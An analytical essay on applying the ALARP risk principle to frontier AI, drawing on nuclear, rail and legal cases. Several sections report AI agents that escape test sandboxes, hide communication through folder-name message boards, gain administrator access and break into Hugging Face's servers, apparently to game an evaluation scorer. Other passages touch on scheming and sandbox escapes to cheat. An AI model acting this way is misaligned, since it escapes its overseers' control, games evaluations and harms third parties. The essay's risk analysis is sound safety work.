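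Oil & Gas UK rejects such arguments outright. It reasons that the operator installed the measure in the first place, so restoring it must count as good practice, which the operator has to meet whatever the calculation shows. The exception is when the original reason for the measure has gone, for example because the hazard no longer exists. The position has some credibility because an industry body is holding its own members to a strict rule.

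ONRSR is more permissive. It lets a company remove a control on limited occasions if maintenance has become much more expensive, if newer controls now do the same job, if it interferes with another control, or if the law never required it. The company must first carry out a thorough risk assessment. It may not remove a control just to save money without asking whether the control is still reasonably practicable. Nor may it neglect a low-risk group to spend more on people at higher risk. HSE expected inspectors to treat any relaxation as exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

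Oil & Gas UK infers that a measure was necessary if somebody installed it. That cannot always be right, since a cautious operator may install something the law did not require. ONRSR's approach is more logical, but it gives companies more room to argue, and they have a reason to do so because their saving is certain while the accident they risk may never happen. A regulator with few inspectors might reasonably prefer Oil & Gas UK's cruder rule.

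Regulators have been firmer about the argument that a short remaining life justifies leaving out an improvement. ONRSR accepts this as the main reason only if the end date is irrevocably fixed. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that the British nuclear regulator ONR wrote for its inspectors, sets the same condition and says the remaining life should typically be ten years or less.

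Frontier AI would test these rules quickly because developers replace their models often. A developer could argue that a new safeguard is not worth building for a model it will withdraw in six months, then say the same about the next model. A fixed withdrawal date would not prevent this, since the next model would bring back the same hazard. An inspector would have to assess the safeguard over the whole series of models, as if they were one plant.

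Removing a safeguard can be justified in AI too. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology will also block some harmless questions from students, and a developer may later have a more accurate way to tell the two apart. Under ONRSR's approach, the developer could switch off the old filter after showing that the new method does the same job, but not merely because the filter was annoying customers.

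### Safety paperwork and safer designs

Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) offers a possible explanation for why people keep producing documents like the Nimrod safety case. Rae and Provan distinguish the activities that an organisation carries out in the name of safety from the prevention of harm in its operations. Organisations have other reasons for these activities, such as showing outsiders that they take safety seriously, so the activities can continue even when they prevent no harm. The article is theoretical and presents no new accident data.

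Rae, Provan and two co-authors had earlier given the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents and roles that accumulate without making operational work safer. They say it arises, for example, when two departments require the same form, or when a rule made for one dangerous job spreads to jobs where it makes no sense. Both articles explain how a safety file can satisfy everyone who asks for it while the machine stays unchanged, but neither measures how many ALARP demonstrations are rituals, and the true share could be small.

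People who follow the test as a ritual do not always end up approving the company's first design. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which complained of a "ratchet" in the British nuclear industry, also found that companies and inspectors treat good practice as compulsory, which leads to "excessive nugatory effort", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Staff who follow a procedure without asking what it achieves may add useless equipment just as readily as they approve a bad design.

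Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the British company ICI, had a more practical objection. In *Looking beyond ALARP* (2005), he argued that engineers should ask whether they can remove a hazard before they ask whether its risk is ALARP. He had long promoted inherently safer design, which means using less of a dangerous material, or a safer one, so that less can go wrong and the plant needs fewer protective systems. His evidence came from accidents and plant designs, not statistics.

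The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, which killed 28 people, shows what he had in mind. The plant circulated a large quantity of hot, flammable cyclohexane because only a small part of it reacted on each pass. Better pipes and alarms would have made a leak less likely, but a process that converted more of the cyclohexane on each pass would have left far less of it to leak.

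Like Kletz, ONR and Oil & Gas UK rank eliminating a hazard above controlling it. But elimination is usually affordable only at the concept stage, as in the flammable liquid example, so a company that first applies ALARP to a finished plant will mostly compare alarms, barriers and procedures.

### Safety cases for models that already exist

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York make a related complaint about frontier AI. They compared research papers on safety cases for AI models with practice in older industries, where engineers start the safety case when development starts and revise it until they retire the system. In much of the AI research, developers write the safety case after building the model, to support a decision about releasing it. The system then counts as safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it.

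Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace. Engineers do test how an aircraft's propellers withstand a bird strike, but the aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it got through tests without crashing. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI could become "paper safety", documents that only confirm a conclusion. They do not think AI researchers intend this, and they consider the testing methods rigorous.

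Their criticism also matters because researchers recommend safety cases for AI based on their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. If developers adopt the name without the practices, that experience no longer supports the recommendation.

The charge applies only partly to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, one of the papers they criticise. It assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. It notes that some industries begin the safety case before development, and suggests that AI developers could use one to decide whether to start a training run. It also acknowledges that critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

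Its worked example fits the York description better. The imaginary developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, using evidence that includes tests and expert reviews of the finished model. The outline does not cover how the developer might have built the model differently.

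That example would not satisfy ALARP, which requires more than meeting a numerical target. So the York criticism applies more to a particular kind of safety case than to ALARP, which Feakins and colleagues favour. Their evidence is also limited, because they reviewed published papers, and developers may weigh safety earlier in their private work than the papers suggest.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to reduce "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Feakins and colleagues report that the risk fell from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They describe this as an implicit argument about risk reduction and say the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

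ONR reduces the ALARP test to asking what more the duty-holder could do and why it should not do it. The two percentages show how much one safeguard achieved, but they are not enough to answer either question, because they don't show which other safeguards OpenAI considered, what those would have cost or why it left them out. They are also rates of behaviour in tests, so somebody would have to estimate how often scheming in real use would lead to harm, and how severe that harm would be, before using them in the ALARP formula.

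The law requires Australian rail operators to keep a detailed record of each risk assessment. ONRSR, the national rail safety regulator, says this record must include the reasons for selecting or rejecting every control the operator considered, and for a decision to do nothing. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's risks and safeguards. If they also listed the safeguards they had rejected, with reasons, readers could see whether they had considered retraining the model or delaying its release.

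### What defenders can answer

Because the duty-holder bears the burden of proof, a company gains nothing in principle by considering only a few options. But someone has to know enough to identify the safeguards it left out. Inspectors of chemical plants know what other plants do. For the newest AI models, most of the people with the necessary knowledge work for the developers.

A stronger reply is that a company need not wait until it has made its choices to apply the ALARP test. In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, its guidance to inspectors on design, HSE attaches particular importance to safety from concept selection through to detailed specification. Operators of nuclear sites and some other hazardous facilities must show that a design is ALARP before construction begins. ONR expects nuclear operators to consider options at each design stage, beginning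 with the safest, and to record partial measures and combinations as well as complete solutions. An operator may use a quick, simple measure while it prepares a better one, provided it then puts the better one in place.

Applied this early, the test is hard to use as a rubber stamp, because the expensive part of the design does not exist yet. Feakins and colleagues suggest that in the early stages of an AI project, a developer could change its training data or methods to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before adopting a new architecture, managers could consider whether it would make the model more capable but its reasoning harder for people to follow. Both decisions are easy to change on paper, but after a training run, leaving dangerous material out of the data means training again.

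Even developers who start early will sometimes face a late choice through no fault of their own, because they discover some of what a model can do only after they have trained it. A regulator could still discourage avoidable lateness by disregarding any extra cost that an earlier assessment would have saved. In the chemical plant example, it would then compare the £5 million limit with the £2 million cost at the concept stage. British guidance does not go that far, but HSE could address the point in its current review of the ALARP guidelines for inspectors that it published in 2001.

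Defenders also say that a rule is not wrong just because people misuse it. Haddon-Cave did not conclude that the armed forces should abandon safety cases, and if the law set a fixed limit on risk instead, a developer could adjust its estimate until the model came in below the limit. The logic is correct, but a government choosing a rule has to consider how easily companies will misuse it and who will notice. The Nimrod safety case was accepted even though BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the ministry's own team all had a part in it. A nuclear operator has to convince ONR before it builds. Frontier developers have no equivalent inspector to convince before a training run, when changing the plan is easiest.

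## The objection that AI's hazards cannot be listed in advance

The ALARP comparison starts from a list of hazards. If a hazard is missing from the list, the company makes no comparison for it and takes no precaution against it, and the hazard adds nothing to *R*₀ in the formula. The company can then do every later step correctly and still leave people unprotected.

No dangerous industry can list all its hazards in advance. Critics think this problem is much worse for frontier AI, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

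### What the law expects a company to foresee

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal ruled that "risk" means the possibility of danger. The trustees had been convicted after inspectors found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in two of the museum's cooling towers, although nobody had fallen ill. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* notes that the court, which dismissed their appeal, thought a narrower reading would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the 1974 Act.

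The possibility must still be real. Estates Gazette reported the later appeal of a headmaster convicted after a child's accident on his school's outdoor steps. An expert with 30 years in health and safety had never known such well-built steps to attract scrutiny under the Act. The headmaster won because the prosecution had to prove a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one. HSE's withdrawn note for inspectors of hazardous sites similarly limited the ALARP duty to "reasonably foreseeable hazardous events".

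Engineers already knew that cooling towers could spread legionnaires' disease, but *Baker v Quantum Clothing* concerned a danger that most employers in an industry had not recognised. According to Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, Mrs Baker worked from 1971 to 1989 in a Nottinghamshire factory, where noise of between 85 and 90 decibels damaged her hearing. The government's 1972 code of practice had treated 90 decibels as the limit, so the courts had to decide when an ordinary employer should have protected its workers against lower levels.

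The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held that a workplace is either safe or not, whatever the employer could have foreseen. Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), an account by the claimant's barristers, notes that the ruling put the start of the duty at 1978, about twelve years earlier than previously understood. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2011 by three votes to two, with the majority judging safety by the knowledge and standards of the time. As a result, according to Cetnik and Keen's *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court*, the average employer was not in breach for noise below 90 decibels before 1 January 1990.

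The two dissenting judges, who sided with Mrs Baker, thought that safety does not depend on foresight. But they accepted that reasonable practicability does, according to the UK Supreme Court's official summary (2011). So even they would have let an employer's foresight count in the ALARP comparison.

*Baker* was a civil case under an older statute, and a criminal court applying section 3 of the 1974 Act need not follow it in every detail. Still, it suggests that an AI developer would have a good defence if its model caused a kind of harm that nobody in the field had reason to expect. The defence would be narrower than the knitting companies', because they could rely on an official code and no British regulator has written one for frontier models. The ruling also protected the average employer. In negligence, English courts expect more of a company that knows more than its peers about a danger,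 and developers usually know more than anyone else about their own models.

### Why a model's abilities are hard to predict

A developer who trains a language model chooses the data, the size of the model and the behaviour to reward, but nobody can yet work out in advance exactly which abilities will result. An engineer who designs a pump, by contrast, chooses its pressure. The developer may want a model that writes and repairs software, but a model that can do this well has also learned much of what it would need to break into a computer.

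Developers therefore test the trained model. A test cannot easily show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails may succeed with better instructions, a better harness or more time. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how scores change with the amount of reasoning the model does, because a single score would not show this.

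The same document contains a recent example of the difficulty. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI reported that the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Within days, an agent running on Sol executed its own code on a server at another company. The agent was repeating a technique that other agents had worked out, so the test result was not simply wrong. But a developer relying on it would have underestimated what the model could do alongside other agents.

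Older claims that abilities appear suddenly are more doubtful. In 2022 a group led by Google researchers reported that some abilities, such as adding long numbers, were almost absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Stanford researchers replied the next year that much of the jump came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 per cent, and one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will score 59 per cent. The underlying skill may have improved steadily, and a finer measure would have shown that improvement before the scores jumped.

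That reply reassures only a developer that already knows which ability to measure. Many harms also resemble the strict test, because an intruder has to get through every stage of an attack. Steady improvement at each stage can therefore produce a sudden change in what the intruder achieves. OpenAI finds the same fact reassuring, because a chain of steps gives it several places to put a safeguard.

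### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act over many steps, for example by typing commands. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To pass a task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

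OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact agents working on other tasks. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with hacking, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. The agents could still fetch software through Artifactory, a shared package store connected to the internet.

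In its August technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble back to the spring. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in the package store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed at about that time. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the store. A security alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The store crashed on 4 July. Responders then discovered how far the agents had got, closed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the store.

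Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet. They also built a new message board, this time by writing messages as folder names. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

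OpenAI's agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its own network.

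Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

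METR's account has limits. Its small team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to review more than a thousand very long transcripts that it could not read unaided. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, although METR reported that the text notes any removal important to its conclusions.

### Which parts anyone had foreseen

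OpenAI had foreseen that an agent might reach the internet without permission, but it underestimated the hazard. Its network controls were partly meant to prevent this. The company says the controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, which is close to an ALARP comparison.

The closest published warning from outside the company was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), released in May, which assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that could withstand serious efforts to stop them. METR expected such groups to become considerably harder to stop within months. Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already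 misbehaving* adds that METR also flagged the risk of collusion between agents. The July agents did not fully match METR's description, because OpenAI had started them itself and many stopped when their test runs ended.

OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-5.6 was less help. It reported that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user intended, though still rarely. It did not cover the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had argued shortly before the attack that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a better guide to this sort of risk than assessing one model when it goes on sale. The July case supports that view.

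Nobody seems to have published a warning that hundreds of agents working on separate tasks would organise themselves through folder names. Whether this counts against ALARP depends on how detailed a hazard list has to be. A fire engineer lists "fire in the store room" without predicting which spark will start it. A developer could likewise have listed "an agent gets out of its sandbox and attacks another company" in 2025, and that entry would have been enough to start looking for precautions.

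By late May OpenAI also had evidence from its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Under the reasoning in *Baker*, a developer in that position would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the hazard, even if the team that saw it had not told the people in charge of security. The responders on 27 June could also have taken a precaution that required little sacrifice, since stopping one evaluation would have meant some delay and lost computing time. The case is better evidence that a company can fail to use what it knows than that the hazard was unknowable.

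### The case that developers are overconfident

In 2025, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examined the public frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it as staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The views in the paper are their own, not the institute's.

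Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies identify particular risks but do not estimate the total. Google DeepMind based its thresholds on the main *foreseeable* paths to severe harm, and OpenAI tested against the worst case it *knew* of. Collman and colleagues compare developers to people crossing a minefield. Most try to avoid the mines they can detect and some research better detectors, but hardly any allow for mines they cannot detect.

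Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that it had examined every substantial threat. In the same document, it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic would have had good reason to exclude it if it had estimated the risk to be low, but not because it didn't understand the risk.

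They want each developer to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, that its tests have missed one, and that its safeguards will fail. The developer should then state the remaining risk, even if the figure is a guess, so that others can criticise it. NASA publishes estimates of this kind.

An ALARP calculation could include such a figure. Suppose stricter isolation for test environments would cost £30 million a year and prevent £1 million of harm a year from the escapes that a developer has thought of. Suppose also that the disproportion factor is 10 and that isolation would prevent a quarter of the harm from hazards that nobody has named.

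| Yearly harm expected from unnamed hazards | Total harm that isolation prevents | Limit on required spending | Must the developer pay £30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | £1 million | £10 million | No |
| £4 million | £2 million | £20 million | No |
| £8 million | £3 million | £30 million | Only just |
| £20 million | £6 million | £60 million | Yes |

Nobody can measure the risk from hazards that have not been identified. But leaving that risk out of an ALARP calculation has the same effect as setting it at zero, which is also a guess and always favours spending less.

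The critique has weaknesses. The frameworks it examines date from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten theirs. Collman and colleagues infer from gaps in public documents that the companies' real plans have the same gaps, which outsiders cannot check. They also start from the belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so they expect any honest estimate to count against the developers.

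The critics' comparisons with older industries reflect better on ALARP than on AI companies. Oil companies investigate accidents partly to find and document unknown risks, and nuclear plants have enough spare protection to survive some failures that nobody predicted. British operators in both industries work under ALARP. The duty leaves room for engineers to assume that they have missed something, although the formula does not mention this.

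### Searching for hazards systematically

Chemical engineers use a systematic method to list hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe and applies a fixed set of words to each flow, such as "none", "more", "reverse" and "other than". Applying "reverse" to a feed pipe makes the team work out what would happen if the contents ran backwards.

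Ziosi and colleagues point to recent proposals that adapt hazard-search methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. They call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A study of this sort might have identified the hazards in OpenAI's package store. The intended flow was software coming in from the internet to an agent. "Reverse" suggests an agent using the store to send requests out. "Other than" suggests something besides software passing through it, such as messages between agents. Together they cover the internet access and the message board, without the team needing to know about any particular flaw. This is easy to say afterwards, and a team in April might have dismissed both ideas as far-fetched, but security engineers routinely ask such questions about shared services.

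A structured search for hazards needs a drawing of the system. A test environment has one, but a model has no equivalent, because nobody can go through it part by part and write down what each part enables it to do. Structured searches are therefore likely to be better at finding ways out of a sandbox than at predicting what a model could do outside it.

### Reporting incidents

Developers can also learn about hazards from near misses. HSE expects duty-holders to keep their risks under review as new knowledge appears, so a near miss at one company should lead others to revise their hazard lists. After OpenAI's disclosure, METR urged AI companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and to have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already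 documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, and that Anthropic had reported agents that escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

The July case shows that a report achieves little unless it reaches someone with the authority to act. Six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board's existence or significance, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. OpenAI has since promised a single procedure for such cases, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

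*Baker* gives companies an incentive not to record near misses, because a record is evidence that the company knew about the hazard, and without one it can more easily plead ignorance. Voluntary reporting might therefore penalise the most careful developers. Compulsory reporting would remove much of the advantage of keeping no records, and Californian and EU law already require frontier developers to report some incidents.

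### Precautions against hazards nobody has named

Some precautions work without a complete list of hazards. A wall around a chemical tank holds back a spill whatever caused it. HSE treats ignorance of a hazard separately from uncertainty about a known one, but a general precaution can help with both. For AI, the obvious examples are isolating the system, limiting what an agent may access, monitoring for broad kinds of bad behaviour, and being able to stop everything quickly.

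Isolation was already in place in July, and it failed. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the route by which agents had gained administrator access, removed the shared password and restricted the requests that agents could send. Agents got round these repairs almost at once. On 20 July OpenAI took much broader measures. It first cut off all outbound network access for the affected research environment, then removed the package store from it. These measures would have closed the route through the store whichever flaw the agents had found. OpenAI also stopped work on the main model involved, and it now wants several independent barriers so that the failure of one does not open the rest.

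OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying the incident, and the system may do worse on an attack its designers have not seen.

General precautions also interfere with testing. OpenAI had provided the package store because many tasks need extra software, and it had switched off the usual safeguards because they would have hidden the abilities it was trying to measure. For some tests, a developer could load the software beforehand and do without any connection. Where that is impossible, the developer has to decide how much testing to give up for the extra isolation. In the £30 million example, that decision depended on the figure for hazards that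 nobody had named.

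## The objection that the test assumes a settled design

Critics argue that the ALARP test comes from industries where a system stays much the same for years after it is assessed. A frontier developer may change its model, or the software around it, within weeks. Even if the developer had found every hazard and weighed every precaution, its finding that the risk was ALARP would apply only to the system it had assessed, which may no longer be in use.

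### What a nuclear finding covers

Nuclear engineers start from a design basis, the fixed set of conditions and faults that a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers cannot analyse every possible flood or aircraft crash, so they pick a justified worst case of each kind, such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that the plant can cope with it. They can then treat milder events of the same kind as covered.

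The safety case also identifies the limits and conditions within which the operator must run the plant, such as a maximum temperature or pressure. An ALARP finding therefore concerns one design, operated within those limits and conditions. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

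Plants do change, and the operator's licence controls how. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors, defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs, software updates and the planned disabling of a safety interlock. The operator must assess the safety of a change before making it, keep a register of current and planned changes, and stop if ONR tells it to. Condition 15 in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) also requires a periodic review, normally every ten years, in which the operator compares the whole plant with modern standards.

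### What changes in a general-purpose model

A developer that reached an ALARP finding about a model would face more kinds of change, and would control only some of them.

| What changes | Does the developer control it? | Does the earlier evidence still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Yes | No, because both abilities and behaviour may differ |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples | Only while it keeps the weights private | Partly, but trained refusals may weaken |
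| System instructions, the standing text that tells the model how to behave | Partly, because business customers write their own | Mostly for abilities, less so for behaviour |
| Tools, such as web access or a command line | Partly, because customers connect their own | For what the model knows, but not for what it can do |
| Harness | Partly, because customers can build their own | Only if the tests used a harness at least as good |
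| Users | Partly, through rules on access | For the model's abilities, but not for the likelihood of misuse |
| Uses | Very little | Only for uses close to those tested |

New weights can change the risk in either direction. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the company's own test, and a score of zero does not mean Astra would never do so in real use. But a developer that had worked out how much isolation Sol needed would have to do the work again for Astra, without knowing beforehand whether Astra would need more or less.

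Companies that build products on someone else's model have even less control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may update the model without telling them, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. A hospital that had shown the risks of its AI assistant to be ALARP could then be running a different model under the same name. Some suppliers offer fixed, dated versions but eventually withdraw them.

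Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even if a model never changed, its developer would not know where it will be used, because developers sell models as components for many applications. Harm depends on those surroundings. Pilots and reactor operators are trained for one system, while anyone may use a chatbot for almost anything. Developers could choose worst cases for AI, as nuclear engineers do for floods, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers could easily list enough to cover the possibilities.

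### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent under another, the Provider Adapter.

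Those are the best results under each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing the same settings gives a fairer picture:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

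OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

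A safety test therefore measures a model together with its harness. A safety case that rests on a model's lack of ability can fail without any change to the weights if customers use a better harness than the testers did. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already use both settings, so the lower score came from conditions that its customers would not normally meet.

The result does not show that a better harness would raise dangerous abilities by as much. ARC Prize warns that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Planning a cyberattack may depend either more or less on remembering earlier moves than playing these games does.

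Earlier tests can keep some of their value after a change of harness. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent under the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, so a developer that had tested with that harness would have had little left to learn about Astra's ability at these games. Developers can reduce the problem by testing dangerous abilities in the strongest harness they can build, although a customer may later build a stronger one.

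An ALARP assessment must also compare versions under the same harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The same mistake in an assessment would misstate how much a new version had added to the risk.

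### When the assessment takes longer than the version lasts

Suppose a full assessment takes three months and starts the day a version ships, and a new version replaces the old one every two months. Version 1 ships on 1 January and version 2 replaces it on 1 March. The assessors finish with version 1 on 1 April, a month after its withdrawal. They finish with version 2 on 1 June, a month after version 3 has replaced it.

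On these assumptions, the deployed version never has a finding of its own while it is in service. In its first month, the newest finding is about the model two versions earlier, and in its second month, it is about the version that the deployed one replaced.

Starting earlier helps, but only if the developer stops changing the version while the assessors work on it.

| Assessment starts | Finding arrives | Share of the version's life without a finding |
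|---|---|---|
| On release | One month after withdrawal | 100% |
| One month before release | On withdrawal | 100% |
| Two months before release | Halfway through its life | 50% |
| Three months before release | On release | 0% |

Under the arrangement in the last row, each version reaches customers three months after it is finished, but a new one still ships every two months, provided the developer can run two assessments at once when they overlap. To release a version without a finding, the developer would have to count the delay as part of the sacrifice and show that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

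The two-month interval is realistic, since OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and Astra followed about eight weeks later. The three-month figure is a guess, and a developer that automated most of its testing might need much less time.

The version's short life is a weak excuse for the gap, because ONR does not generally accept short duration alone as justification for a temporary rise in risk. *Edwards* is a bigger problem for the developer. If a model caused harm before its finding arrived, the developer would be in much the same position as the National Coal Board, unless it could show that the previous finding still applied.

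### The continuing duty to review

Defenders can reply that British law never assumed a settled design. Section 3 of the 1974 Act covers the way an employer runs its business, and the business continues when the product changes. HSE told its inspectors that duty-holders have a continuing duty to review their risks and the possible precautions as circumstances, technology and knowledge change. ONR also treats the duty as ongoing. ALARP applies to building sites too, which change every day. The duty can exist without a design basis, which is one industry's method of showing compliance.

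Review is necessary even when the system stays the same. In 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had defences against one of about 6 metres. Three years earlier, the plant's operator had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The operator needed to act on this new knowledge, which strict control of modifications would not have ensured.

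Review can also make a rejected precaution compulsory. If the limit on required spending is £10 million a year, and better technology cuts the yearly cost of a safeguard from £30 million to £8 million, the developer must install it, including for older models still in service.

This answers the legal objection, since a developer could not rely on a finding about last year's model. But HSE set no general interval for reviews, so it remains unclear how soon after a change the review must come. A foreman can see a newly dug trench and knows the standard way to support its sides, but a developer has to test a new model to learn which hazards it brings. The developer's schedule leaves too little time for that testing.

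### Grading changes by what could go wrong

Nuclear operators can replace a valve without reassessing the whole plant. ONR expects them to sort modifications into categories, typically four, according to what could happen if someone designed or carried out the change badly. Changes in the top category usually need ONR's approval, and include those that could expose people outside the site to more than about 5 millisieverts. The bottom category contains changes that could not affect nuclear safety.

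In general, the operator must choose the category as if no safety system would work. ONR also tells inspectors to consider the combined effect of several modifications and to check that operators have not split a major change into smaller ones that attract less scrutiny.

A frontier developer could sort its changes in the same way. New wording that makes a chatbot more polite might belong near the bottom, and a tool that lets it run commands on other computers might belong near the top. Switching off the usual safeguards for a test, as OpenAI did in July, resembles deliberately disabling an interlock, which would need its own safety assessment in a nuclear plant.

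New weights are harder to grade. Engineers can often show that a change to one part of a plant cannot affect the reactor, because walls and separate circuits isolate it, but a model has no such divisions. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If a developer cannot limit the effects of retraining in advance and must ignore its safeguards when choosing the category, nearly every new version of a highly capable model goes into the top category.

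ONR sometimes relaxes this rule at existing sites, where an operator may take limited credit for a proven safety system if the modification clearly leaves it unaffected. A separate filter that checks a model's output might qualify, but trained refusals would not, because retraining alters them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such external checks, which they call guards, because engineers can understand a simple guard much better than the model behind it. A developer that kept the guard fixed while the model changed would have one settled part of the design, but would still need evidence that the guard worked against a more capable model.

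The nuclear rules offer another shortcut to operators building several reactors of one design. If the overall risk is low and the operator makes a suitable case, ONR lets a completed plant serve as the template for the next, generally without reopening the old ALARP arguments. The operator must still take account of experience and differences between the sites. An AI developer could claim the same treatment for a nearly identical successor, but would first have to show that the two models behave alike.

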